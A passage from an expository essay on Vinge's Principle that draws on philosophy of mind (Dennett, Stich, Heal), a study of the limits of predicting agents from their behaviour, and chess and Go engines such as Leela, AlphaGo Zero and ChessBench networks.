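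The estimate was about what people do, and the game doesn't show that it was wrong about them. It would be a mistake, though, to apply it to an agent that no longer chose moves as people do. One famous move also doesn't show that such moves are common. Professionals could understand most of AlphaGo's moves in the match, and a predictor who ignored every move that looked bad might have predicted a large share of them correctly. But the predictor would have been wrong about the moves where AlphaGo's judgment most exceeded that of human players, and such errors can decide a game.

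A predictor can safely rule out a move if it has followed the game to the end and found that the move loses however the agent defends afterwards, while some other move doesn't lose. If a move only looks bad to the predictor, that is much weaker evidence that the agent won't play it, and the evidence gets weaker as the agent gets stronger.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

The stance also has trouble with agents that reason worse than the predictor. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in a later collection, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) describes buying a drink from a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change. In Dennett's account, when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent lacked some information or wanted something unexpected before they doubt its rationality. But the natural first thought about the boy is that he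 isn't very good at sums yet. Nobody would conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is trying to steal two cents.

Stich traced the trouble to Dennett's standard of rationality. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't get a sum wrong, and it already believes any unproved theorem that follows from what it knows. Stich imagined Oscar, a safety engineer whose data logically implied that a factory was about to explode. Nobody could have known this at the time, because a mathematician proved the theorem connecting the data to the danger only six months after the accident. An observer who assumed that Oscar was ideally rational would have predicted that he would stop the work.

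Chess players are in Oscar's situation, because the best move follows logically from the rules and the position on the board, just as the danger followed from his data. An ideally rational player who knew the rules would therefore play perfectly, which neither Kasparov nor Deep Blue could do. Someone who took the intentional stance literally would predict perfect play from everyone. That prediction would be wrong for nearly every player, and no human could work out the perfect move in most positions to make it.

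Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The strict reply is that lapses lie outside the intentional stance. A spectator who says that a player will forget about your knight once you move your queen is relying on a rough generalization about human weakness, and a rigorous version of it would belong to the design stance or the physical stance. Dennett compared building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. The softer reply is that people do learn from experience how others go wrong, but they add this knowledge to a basic assumption of rationality.

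Stich preferred the softer reply but wanted to drop the ideal of rationality. He thought people judge others by comparison with themselves, so they easily understand someone who makes a mistake they can imagine making but are baffled by someone whose mistakes are strange to them.

Stich's version seems closer to what a chess player does when predicting a move. A club player who tries to work out what a rational opponent would do is working out what they themselves would do after careful thought. Stich's version also fits Leela's poor record at predicting weak human players, since its only standard for predicting their moves was its own play. Stich was writing about agents that reason worse or more oddly than the predictor. If he is right, an agent that reasons better should be hard to predict for the same reason.

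### Doing the sum yourself

If people predict others by using their own minds, there may be an argument for Vinge's Principle that doesn't depend on copying moves. Simulation theory holds that people predict what others will think by reproducing the others' thinking in themselves. The philosopher Jane Heal gave the version most relevant here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the modern theory to papers that Heal and Robert Gordon published in 1986. The rival view, called the theory theory, is that people rely on a body of general knowledge about how minds work, much of it unconscious.

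Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, attacked an extreme form of the theory theory. On that view, knowing about bank rates doesn't help in predicting what someone else will think about them, because the prediction is about minds, which are a separate subject. Heal argued that the two subjects can't be separated like this. She was willing to grant that people know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But those truths aren't enough to predict what a person with three particular beliefs about bank rates will conclude from them. The predictor has to start from the same three beliefs and think through what follows.

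Heal supported this by arguing that a theory that replaced such thinking would have to specify which background facts matter to any given question and what to conclude when circumstances are unusual. Researchers in artificial intelligence had tried to write such rules down and found it extremely hard. A believer in the theory theory has to suppose that small children have already learned them. Heal limited her claim to the usual cases in ordinary life and didn't claim to have proved that a complete theory of thinking is impossible.

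Suppose Heal is right that predicting a chess player's reasoning means reasoning about chess. Then someone who can't reason about chess at all can't predict Kasparov in the ordinary way, however well they understand people. But this doesn't imply that the predictor must reason about chess as *well* as Kasparov does. The club player in the earlier examples thinks about the same position as Kasparov, as Heal requires, but less well. The competence requirement follows only if we add that the prediction must be exact in every position. The copying argument needs that condition too, and with it reaches the same conclusion without any theory of how people predict each other.

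Heal argues that a human can predict a chess move only by working through the chess itself. This gives us reason to doubt that a brilliant psychologist with no interest in chess could predict Kasparov's every move. The copying argument doesn't rule out such a psychologist; it shows only that they would be able to play like him.

*Rethinking Co-cognition* (Nichols and Stich 1998) tries to construct a predictor who does without co-cognition, Heal's later name for this kind of thinking. Jack, an atheist, knows nothing about Pam's religion. He hears that she believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", and two other things in the same vocabulary. He has no idea whether she also believes that Sam will lose his Clear. Someone then tells him four more of her beliefs, including that hostile bekongs succeed unless something called debination stops them, and that debination can't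 happen to people in Sam's condition. Jack can now work out that she expects Sam to lose his Clear, though he still doesn't know what a bekong is.

Heal replied that Jack at least understands words such as "unless". So Nichols and Stich added a believer called Cam, whose religion has its own symbols even for those words. Jack learns that anyone in Cam's sect who has believed a sentence of one pattern for more than three days comes to believe a sentence of another pattern. He can then predict Cam's next belief by rearranging symbols he doesn't understand.

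The example is a problem for Heal's claim if she meant it to cover every possible case. It doesn't affect the copying argument, which doesn't require the predictor to understand anything. With enough such rules, Jack could answer questions about Cam's religion exactly as Cam would, so an examiner who saw only their answers would give them the same mark. Jack would have Cam's competence, though much of the credit would belong to whoever supplied the rules. A chess psychologist would need similar rules that lead from any position to Kasparov's move, and nobody has found a set that doesn't involve working out the chess.

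Nichols and Stich accepted as obvious a weaker version of Heal's claim, that people usually predict others by thinking about the same subject those others are thinking about. If Stich wanted to predict what Nichols would get by adding 123, 456 and 789, they wrote, he would do the sum himself. He would get 1,368, and his prediction would be wrong if Nichols made a mistake. Simulation theorists allow for such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as solving the problem ourselves, with adjustments for evident disparities in things like skill. As with Dennett's stance, it is much easier to adjust for someone less skilled than ourselves than for someone more skilled.

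### When behaviour leaves the beliefs open

Dennett's list of ways to fail began with not knowing the agent's information or goals, which can defeat a predictor of any ability. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much this limits prediction. They start from Dennett's idea that people predict agents by attributing beliefs and goals to them.

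They assume that the agent has a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it always makes the decision with the highest expected payoff according to that model. Observers have watched the agent in one environment and know how often each decision led to each outcome. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in that environment are correct. The environment then changes, and the observers have to predict what the agent will do.

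The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observers can rule out at least one decision because some alternative beats it in every world model that fits what they have seen. It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out every decision but one. When there are only two decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients are of five equally common types that nobody can tell apart, and a patient's blood pressure affects how well each treatment works. The hospital now wants to use the AI on patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows which patients each treatment makes well, without and then with the second drug, according to two world models.

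| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug: A / B | With the drug, model 1: A / B | With the drug, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | ill / well | ill / well | ill / well |
| 2 | poor | ill / well | ill / ill | well / ill |
| 3 | poor | well / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| 4 | good | well / well | well / well | well / well |
| 5 | poor | ill / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
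| Share well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models give the same results without the drug, so watching the AI in its original environment cannot show which one it has. They differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. An AI with model 1 will choose treatment B for patients on the drug, and an AI with model 2 will choose A.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the change fixes some variable at a given value, as the drug does with blood pressure. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. For a decision *d*, let *p*(*d*) be the share of past cases in which the variable already had that value, and *m*(*d*) the average payoff in those cases. When the agent knows nothing more about the individual case, the observers can rule out a decision *e* if and only if, for some other decision *d*,

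*p*(*d*) × *m*(*d*) > *p*(*e*) × *m*(*e*) + 1 − *p*(*e*).

The left side is the worst that *d* could do after the change, given what the observers saw in the relevant cases and assuming a payoff of 0 in all the others. The right side is the best that *e* could do, assuming a payoff of 1 in all the others. If the left side is larger, *d* is better than *e* in every world model that fits the evidence. Otherwise, *e* is at least as good as *d* in some model that fits.

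In the medical example, 40% of patients already had good blood pressure. Of these patients, all got well on B and half got well on A. So between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug would get well with B, and between 20% and 80% with A. The ranges overlap, so the observers can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure, with the same results among them, the ranges would have been 90% to 100% for B and 45% to 55% for A, and the observers could have been certain that B was better. When decisions don't affect the variable, the condition simplifies to *m*(*d*) − *m*(*e*) > (1 − *p*)/*p*. Since payoffs can't differ by more than 1, observers can rule something out only if the new situation already made up more than half of what they saw.

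The agent often does know something more, such as the patient's age. Let *q*(*d*) be the share of past cases that had both the relevant value and the same age, with *m*(*d*) now the average payoff in those. The condition becomes

*q*(*d*) × *m*(*d*) / [*q*(*d*) + 1 − *p*(*d*)] > [*q*(*e*) × *m*(*e*) + 1 − *p*(*e*)] / [*q*(*e*) + 1 − *p*(*e*)].

The reasoning is the same, except that the unobserved cases might now all be patients of that age, so they also count in the denominators.

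The paper also shows that watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, and neither it nor the observers know how, the observers can't rule out anything, however long they have watched. Bellot and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the agent's beliefs are exactly right. In the medical example, the advantage of B over A for patients on the drug could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Allowing the AI's beliefs about familiar cases to be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, widened this range to between −0.55 and 0.88.

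These limits come from what the observers don't know about the AI, not from a lack of skill. The paper assumes that they can do any calculation they need, and in the original environment they can work out exactly what the AI will choose. A cleverer observer with the same records would do no better in the new environment, but anyone told that the AI has model 2 could predict its choice by counting the entries in the table. Telling a club player what Deep Blue "believes" would not help in the same way, because the player already knows the rules, the position and the machine's goal, and still can't find the move.

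An agent whose beliefs are unknown can also be hard to predict even if it isn't good at its task. Suppose model 1 is true but the AI has model 2. It will give treatment A to patients on the second drug, and 20% of them will get well. A doctor who ran a trial on these patients would learn that 80% of them get well with treatment B, and could treat them far better than the AI does. The doctor still couldn't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose.

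## Tic-tac-toe, endgame tables and forced moves

Most adults can't find the best move in a typical chess position, but they can in tic-tac-toe. According to Juul's *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, the game can go in 255,168 different ways, but a few simple habits are enough never to lose, so even a perfect machine can't beat a careful adult. Vinge's Principle is about predicting an agent more competent than the predictor, and no agent can be more competent at tic-tac-toe than an adult who plays this well.

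Arbital says that Vinge's principle may fail where a game is so simple and closed that people already know the best play. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* limits the principle to "rich" domains, those too complicated for an agent of a given intelligence to make perfect decisions. Whether a domain is rich therefore depends on who is predicting, so tic-tac-toe can be rich for a five-year-old who can't yet work out the best moves.

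An Alignment Forum entry, *rich domain*, places "logical" tic-tac-toe at the bottom of a scale of richness, below chess and Go, but places "real-world tic-tac-toe" above all three. A real opponent can distract the other player or redraw the grid, and knowing the game perfectly doesn't help anyone predict that. The rest of this section assumes the agent follows the rules.

### One safe reply out of eight

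The squares are numbered 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom. X has opened in the top left corner, square 1, and a machine playing O has eight possible replies, seven of which lose. The table shows how each one loses, with mirror-image replies on the same line.

| O's reply | How X wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | X takes 3, O has to block at 2, X takes 7 and threatens both 4 and 5 |
| 3 (or 7) | X takes 7, O has to block at 4, X takes 9 and threatens both 5 and 8 |
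| 2 (or 4) | X takes 5, O has to block at 9, X takes 7 and threatens both 3 and 4 |
| 6 (or 8) | X takes 5, O has to block at 9, X takes 3 and threatens both 2 and 7 |

The remaining reply, the centre, draws. Anyone who has worked this out can predict that the machine will take the centre if it is trying not to lose, however intelligent it is. The copying argument still holds, because the predictor can match the machine's play, but the predictor could already do that before making any predictions.

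However, competence depends on the range of opponents, and even in tic-tac-toe a player can do better against careless ones. If X opens in a corner and then plays correctly, seven of O's eight possible replies lose, whereas if X opens in the centre, only the four edge replies do. X can avoid losing with either opening, but a player who always starts in the corner will probably beat more beginners.

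### Forced moves in hard games

Even in a hard game, many moves are as easy to predict as O's reply in the centre. In checkers, a player who can capture must do so. If Black opens by moving from square 9 to 13 and White replies by moving from 22 to 17, Black's only legal move is a capture that lands on square 22. Anyone who knows the rules can predict that a world champion will make it.

Chess has similar moves, such as recapturing a queen. When a strong player has only one move that gives checkmate, anyone who sees the mate can predict the move. Predicting a recapture is less safe, because a strong player sometimes delays it to play a better move first.

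Predicting forced moves doesn't make the predictor a better player. Let *B*(*s*) be the move the predictor would have played in position *s* without thinking about the agent at all. Playing the predicted move *P*(*s*) instead changes the expected score by

*Q*(*s*, *P*(*s*)) − *Q*(*s*, *B*(*s*)),

where *Q* is, as before, the score to expect if the agent takes over after that move. With a single legal move, *P*(*s*) and *B*(*s*) have to be the same, so the difference is zero. It is also zero for any recapture or checkmate the predictor would have found anyway. Yudkowsky's amateur, who predicts by looking for the best move, has *P*(*s*) = *B*(*s*) everywhere and so gains nothing.

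A high match rate can therefore consist mostly of moves that everyone finds, just as anyone can guess many of the words in a sentence. Suppose a quarter of the moves in Regan and Haworth's tournament games were so obvious that every player found them. On the remaining moves, the 1600-rated players would have matched the engine 24% of the time instead of 42.9%, and the 2700-rated players 42% instead of 56.3%. Excluding the obvious moves would thus widen the gap between the two groups from about 13 percentage points to 18. The true share of obvious moves might be higher or lower, and it will vary with the choice of games.

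### When two moves are equally good

An adult who can predict the machine's reply to a corner opening can't predict the machine's first move when it plays X. All nine openings lead to a draw with good play, so even perfect knowledge of the game doesn't narrow them down.

Charles Babbage, the English inventor who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, also planned an automaton to play tic-tac-toe. He realized that two different moves might be equally good for winning, in which case the machine would try to make both at once. His first remedy was to have it count the games it had won, then play move A if the number was even and move B if it was odd. Rathbone (1952) reprints his account.

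An expert at tic-tac-toe would have to know how many games this automaton had won to predict its moves, and knowing that number doesn't help anyone play tic-tac-toe. A beginner who knew the number and could recognize the two winning moves would predict the automaton better than an expert who didn't know the number.

The designers of a later machine seem to have overlooked the problem. *Play Tic-Tac-Toe with Knuth* (Cox, 2008) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's story of playing against an exhibit at a Chicago museum in the early 1950s. Knuth couldn't beat the machine, so he played as stupidly as possible until it had two winning moves, and it made both of them.

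Arbital's account of how Deep Blue picks a move reasonably ignores exact ties between the engine's estimates, because a deep search with finely graded estimates will rarely rate two moves the same. But a chess position has only three possible values under perfect play (a win, a draw or a loss), so moves are very often equally good. The engine will still rate one of them slightly higher and play it. Predicting which one requires knowing how the engine makes its estimates, as well as knowing chess.

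Checkers shows how little a perfect player needs to predict. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until every line they needed reached a known result. This gave them a strategy that never loses with either colour, although checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

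Such a strategy needs only one good move for its own side in each position, but it must have an answer to every legal move by the opponent. Someone who follows it will never lose and doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do.

In a lost position, every legal move has the same value. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in checkers, after the moves 12–16, 24–19 and 9–13, every move Black can make loses against perfect play. A predictor who knew the value of every position would still have no reason to expect one of Black's moves over another. A human player would probably pick the move that is hardest for White to answer correctly, but finding that move requires knowing what White finds hard.

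### Two winning moves in a solved endgame

Programmers have solved chess endings, though not the whole game, by working backwards from checkmate in the same way. Their endgame tables give the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece set that Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put online in 2025. The set covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games.

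One way to break ties between winning moves is to assume that the agent will take the quickest win, but which win is quickest depends on how distance is measured. Lichess lists three common measures. The first counts the moves to checkmate. The second counts the moves to checkmate or a winning capture or promotion. The third also stops at a winning pawn move, to account for the rule that fifty moves without a capture or pawn move give a draw. If White can capture a rook and mate two moves later, or ignore the rook and mate on the second move, the first measure favours ignoring the rook and the second favours taking it. Two perfect players using these two measures would therefore play different moves.

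Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested the chess engine Leela against endgame tables. Leela's neural network has two outputs. The policy network gives a probability for each move without searching, and the value network estimates a position's expected result. Leela can immediately play the move with the highest policy probability, or use both outputs to guide a tree search. Each step of the search, called a simulation, follows a promising line and evaluates the position it reaches.

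In one of Haque's positions, White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1. Black has a king on a8 and a queen on f5, which is giving check. White has five legal moves. Blocking with the rook on e5 or moving the king to d4 wins. Moving the king to c4, c6 or d6 only draws. The quickest win takes 22 White moves, so very few people could find it without help.

A predictor with an endgame table knows all this at once. If White plays perfectly, the predictor can rule out three of the five moves, but has to guess between the other two. If White is equally likely to play either, the guess will be right half the time. Both moves win, so the predictor could play the move it guessed and still win, even if White would have chosen the other.

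Leela's move depends on how long it searches. With no search or up to 36 simulations, it chooses the winning rook move. From 37 to 80,187 simulations it chooses one of the drawing king moves, and beyond that it switches to the winning king move. The table alone isn't enough to predict which of these Leela will choose. The predictor would need to know the number of simulations and how Leela's network rates the positions reached in the search.

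In a hard position, a predictor that can only find a worse move than the agent's can't name the agent's move except by luck or with help. A predictor as competent as the agent can find moves as good, but to predict the agent's exact moves reliably, it must also know which of several good moves the agent prefers and when the agent will make a mistake.

### How many moves are safe

Ties matter less when there are fewer good moves. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, checked human moves against tables of positions with up to six pieces. They called a move a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A simple model roughly fitted the results. In a position with *n* legal moves, *b* of them blunders, the chance of a blunder is

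*b* / [*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*],

where *c* is how many times likelier the player is to choose any particular safe move than any particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for amateurs playing online and 100 for top tournament players.

Under the model, in a position with twenty legal moves of which only one is safe, a top player has a 100/119, or 84%, chance of finding the safe move, and an amateur has a 15/34, or 44%, chance. A predictor who knows the safe move can therefore expect to name the top player's move 84% of the time. If nineteen of the twenty moves are safe, the top player will almost certainly avoid the blunder, but the safe moves are all equally likely in the model, so the predictor has only about a 5% chance of naming the move played. Real players have preferences, and someone who knew them could do better. Even so, a strong player's move can be much easier to predict in a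 dangerous position than in a harmless one, as long as the predictor can find the safe move.

The only move that avoids defeat can be very difficult to find, because it may be neither the only legal move nor an obvious one. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match against Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov could have drawn on move 66 only by moving his bishop to the corner square h1. He lost, and according to Lichess, analysts took about thirty years to show convincingly that this was the only drawing move. Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often as the number of wrong alternatives grew. They had expected that positions with a single safe move might often be easy, since that move might be the only way to recapture a piece.

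### Counting Leela's mistakes

Researchers can also use endgame tables to count how often a strong player departs from perfect play. Haque had Leela choose one move in each of about 20.6 million four-piece positions, a smaller set of three-piece positions, and a sample of about 830,000 positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. Every position had at least one move that would change the result. Haque counted only such moves as mistakes, so any winning move was correct in a won position. The table gives the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake with a fully trained network.

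| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

With 1,600 simulations, Leela made only 89 mistakes in all the four-piece positions. An early, briefly trained version of its network got about 10% of the positions wrong without search and 0.4% wrong with 1,600 simulations. Even that lower error rate was worse than the fully trained network's without search.

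Mistakes this rare seem to make little difference to the results of whole games. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Jouni and syzygy (2026) discuss a test in which the engine Stockfish played 50,000 games against a copy of itself that used six-piece tables. The version without tables scored 49.82%, too close to even to show a clear benefit from perfect endgame knowledge.

Someone with the tables could very confidently predict that Leela would keep a win in a four-piece ending. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty, except that here the predictor plays the ending better than the agent. Haque's error rates don't measure how often the predictor could name Leela's actual move, because they treat all winning moves alike.

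Leela's mistakes are also not easy to predict from how hard a position looks. Without search, the network made more mistakes when few positions in the tables were the same distance from mate, even if that distance was short. Search corrected most of the mistakes in short wins but sometimes introduced new ones. In 19 of the four-piece positions and 27 of the five-piece ones, the network alone chose a correct move, while searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose a wrong one. A predictor who assumed that Leela would play perfectly after a longer search would have been wrong about all 46.

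## Networks trained to predict the choices of a tree search

Leela makes far more endgame mistakes without its search than with it, but its policy network learned to play by predicting which moves a tree search would choose. An earlier version of the same network guided that search, so a network without search was learning to predict a network with search. A network that could predict every choice would play as well as the search does in a fraction of the time, but no network has done this. Because the policy network is trained only to predict, its strength shows how much competence comes from correctly predicting a stronger player's moves some of the time.

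### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The method became famous with AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random play and saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described it in 2017. AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that does the work of both a policy network and a value network. For any position it gives a probability *p* for each legal move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats these steps:

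1. The program plays games against itself. In each position it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network forecasts the result from there, and the search adds this forecast to the running average of every move on the way.
3. The program works out what share of the simulations began with each legal move. These shares, written π, are the search's choices. For the first 30 moves of a game the program draws its move at random according to the shares, and after that it plays the move with the largest share.
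4. When the game ends, the program labels each position in it with the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Training adjusts the network so that *p* comes closer to π and *v* comes closer to *z*.
6. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

The search improves on the network because it checks the network's suggestions. At each position on its way, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

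average forecast + *k* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *n* is how many simulations have already tried that move, *N* is how many have tried any move there, and *k* is a constant. At first this favours moves with a high *p*. If such a move leads to bad positions, its average falls and the search turns to others. A move that the network rated at 5% can end up with most of the simulations if the positions after it look good.

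For a single position, training reduces the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the forecast of the result. The second measures, over all moves *a*, how badly the network predicted each move's share of the search's simulations. The third penalizes large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, with *c* set to 0.0001. If the search gave one move 80% of its simulations and another 20%, the second term would be 0.69 for a network that rated the two moves equally and 0.50, the lowest possible value in this case, for one that gave them 80% and 20%.

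Only the second term directly changes the move probabilities, though the first affects them indirectly because both outputs share layers of the network. Winning a game does not by itself make the winning moves more likely, whereas it would in most other kinds of trial-and-error learning. If *p* ever matched π exactly, the network could immediately play the moves that had taken it 1,600 simulations to find. Unless play was already perfect, a new search guided by this better network would be stronger still, and the network would have something new to predict.

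Silver and colleagues trained their largest version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its likeliest move, had a rating of 3,055. That was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. But it was 2,130 points below the same network with search, a gap at which the Elo formula, taken literally, implies that the network alone would need over 200,000 games to score one point.

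### Match rate against strength

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that small gains in accuracy at predicting expert moves made AlphaGo much stronger. The comparison covered policy networks of different sizes and at different stages of training. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on 30 million positions from games between human experts, predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time; the best result from any other group at the time was 44.4%.

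*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful figures on networks that predict a search, reporting both match rate and Elo for ten small chess programs. Stockfish labelled the training positions, which came from 10,000 or 100,000 online games. The *move predictors* learned to predict Stockfish's move. The *position raters* learned its estimate of the chance of winning from a position, and the *move raters* learned its estimate for each legal move. Two programs added a search of 100 simulations to the trained networks. DiffuSearch, the paper's own design, fills in Stockfish's next four moves and the positions between them, starting from noise and refining its answer in 20 rounds.

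| Program | Training games | Match rate with Stockfish | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position rater | 10,000 | 21.45% | 1028 |
| Move predictor | 10,000 | 22.10% | 1075 |
| Predictor with search | 10,000 | 27.34% | 1186 |
| Position rater | 100,000 | 28.89% | 1078 |
| Move rater | 10,000 | 31.50% | 1294 |
| Move predictor | 100,000 | 36.58% | 1467 |
| Predictor with search | 100,000 | 38.05% | 1469 |
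| Move rater | 100,000 | 39.76% | 1521 |
| DiffuSearch | 10,000 | 41.31% | 1728 |
| DiffuSearch | 100,000 | 48.66% | 1995 |
| Stockfish | | 100% | 2689 |

Elo rises with match rate down the table, with one program out of order. These networks learned only Stockfish's choices and evaluations, so their skill probably came from learning to predict them. The correlation alone would not show this, because more data and better designs could improve both Elo and match rate.

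Each extra percentage point in match rate goes with about 36 Elo points among the ten trained programs, but with only about 14 between the best of them and Stockfish. We would expect this if many of the remaining mismatches are between moves of nearly equal value. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate for small networks that predict Leela's search. A rise in match rate from 56.6% to 58.5% came with a gain of 83 Elo points, or about 44 per percentage point. They point out that no network could reach 100%, because Leela's self-play has a random element and many positions have several best moves.

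DiffuSearch did better than the move predictors because it was trained to predict more of Stockfish's line of play. It needed the intermediate positions as well as the moves. When Ye and colleagues had it predict only the future moves, its match rate after 10,000 games fell from 41.31% to 15.07%, worse than the plain move predictor. DiffuSearch also runs the network 20 times per move, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation, although it runs no search.

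### From forecasting results to finding moves

The raters in the table were trained to forecast results rather than name moves, and a simple rule turns their forecasts into moves. The largest test of this approach used ChessBench, a collection of positions from 10 million online games with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the labelling took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single machine. The paper's largest network, with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers), forecasts Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest forecast. It reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament between programs. The Stockfish set-up that had labelled its training positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move, reached 2711.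 At that difference, the network would score about 8.5% against that set-up.

Exact forecasts of results are enough to play well, even without knowing which moves the agent will choose. Suppose a predictor can compute *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected score if someone plays move *a* in position *s* and the agent takes over from there, exactly for every move in every position. Suppose also that it always plays the move with the highest *Q*, which we call *P*(*s*). The agent's own move *A*(*s*) was one of the options, so *Q*(*s*, *P*(*s*)) is at least as high as *Q*(*s*, *A*(*s*)), and *c*(*s*), the expected score lost by playing *P*(*s*) instead, is never above zero. As the row of hybrid players showed, these losses add up to the gap between the two average scores. The predictor therefore scores at least as well as the agent, and better wherever it avoids one of the agent's mistakes.

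If the forecasts are of the result under *perfect* play, the same rule gives perfect play. Let *V*(*s*) be that result for the player to move in position *s*, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Each move is worth 1 minus the value of the new position to the opponent, who moves next, and *V*(*s*) is the value of the best move. If a player always chooses a move with the highest value, their own moves never lower the value of their position, and the opponent's replies can't either. When the game ends, that value is the actual result. The position has to include everything that affects the result, such as how close the game is to a draw under the fifty-move rule.

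This is compatible with Vingean uncertainty, under which a spectator can be sure that Deep Blue will win without being able to play like it. The spectator has only one forecast, for the current position. To use the rule, they would need a forecast for the position after each of about thirty legal moves, including moves Deep Blue would never make, and the forecasts would have to be accurate enough to rank the moves. A spectator who is 95% sure of a Deep Blue win after every move can't choose between them. Exact forecasts of the result after every legal move are much harder to get, and anyone who had them would have the agent's competence. They still might not be able to name its moves, just as someone with an endgame table might not be able to name Leela's.

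Real networks' forecasts are only approximate, but they are still useful. The table compares playing the most likely move, playing the move with the best forecast one step ahead, and searching with 400 simulations. The figures for AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and for Leela's 2024 network come from Ruoss and colleagues. Monroe and colleagues tested Leela's newer Chessformer network in a separate tournament. They put the results on the same scale by fixing the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network at its published rating.

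| Network | Likeliest move | Best forecast one step ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (2024) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela (Chessformer) | 2374 | 2466 | not tested |

In every comparison, looking one step ahead beat playing the likeliest move, by 92 to 215 points. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a smaller gain for an earlier Chessformer network, from 2347 to 2385. The comparison isn't quite fair, because looking ahead takes one pass through the network for each legal move, while playing the likeliest move takes only one pass in total.

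Training a program to forecast results also changes which mistakes it makes. Ruoss and colleagues trained two small networks on the same million games, one to predict Stockfish's move and one to forecast the result from a position. The first matched Stockfish's move 56.7% of the time and the second 58.5%, but the second was 257 Elo points stronger. At the rates in the previous section, matching 1.8 percentage points more often would add well under 100 Elo points. The second network's moves must therefore do less harm, on average, when they differ from Stockfish's. A network that learns only the best move gets no information about whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason for the difference in strength.

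The labels gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In won positions it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another, and a few won games ended as draws or even losses. To prevent this, when the five best moves all had forecasts above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. The rating of 2299 therefore partly reflects Stockfish's help in finishing games. It also depends on the opponents, since the same network had a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

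### Higher accuracy, weaker play

Other experiments seem to separate prediction from strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained Leela's Chessformer network further on puzzle solutions alone. It went from solving 93.85% of 100,000 unseen puzzles to solving 96.80%, which removed nearly half of its errors, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. In another experiment, they strongly rewarded the network during training for spreading its probability over many moves. That network still solved 83.1% of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games.

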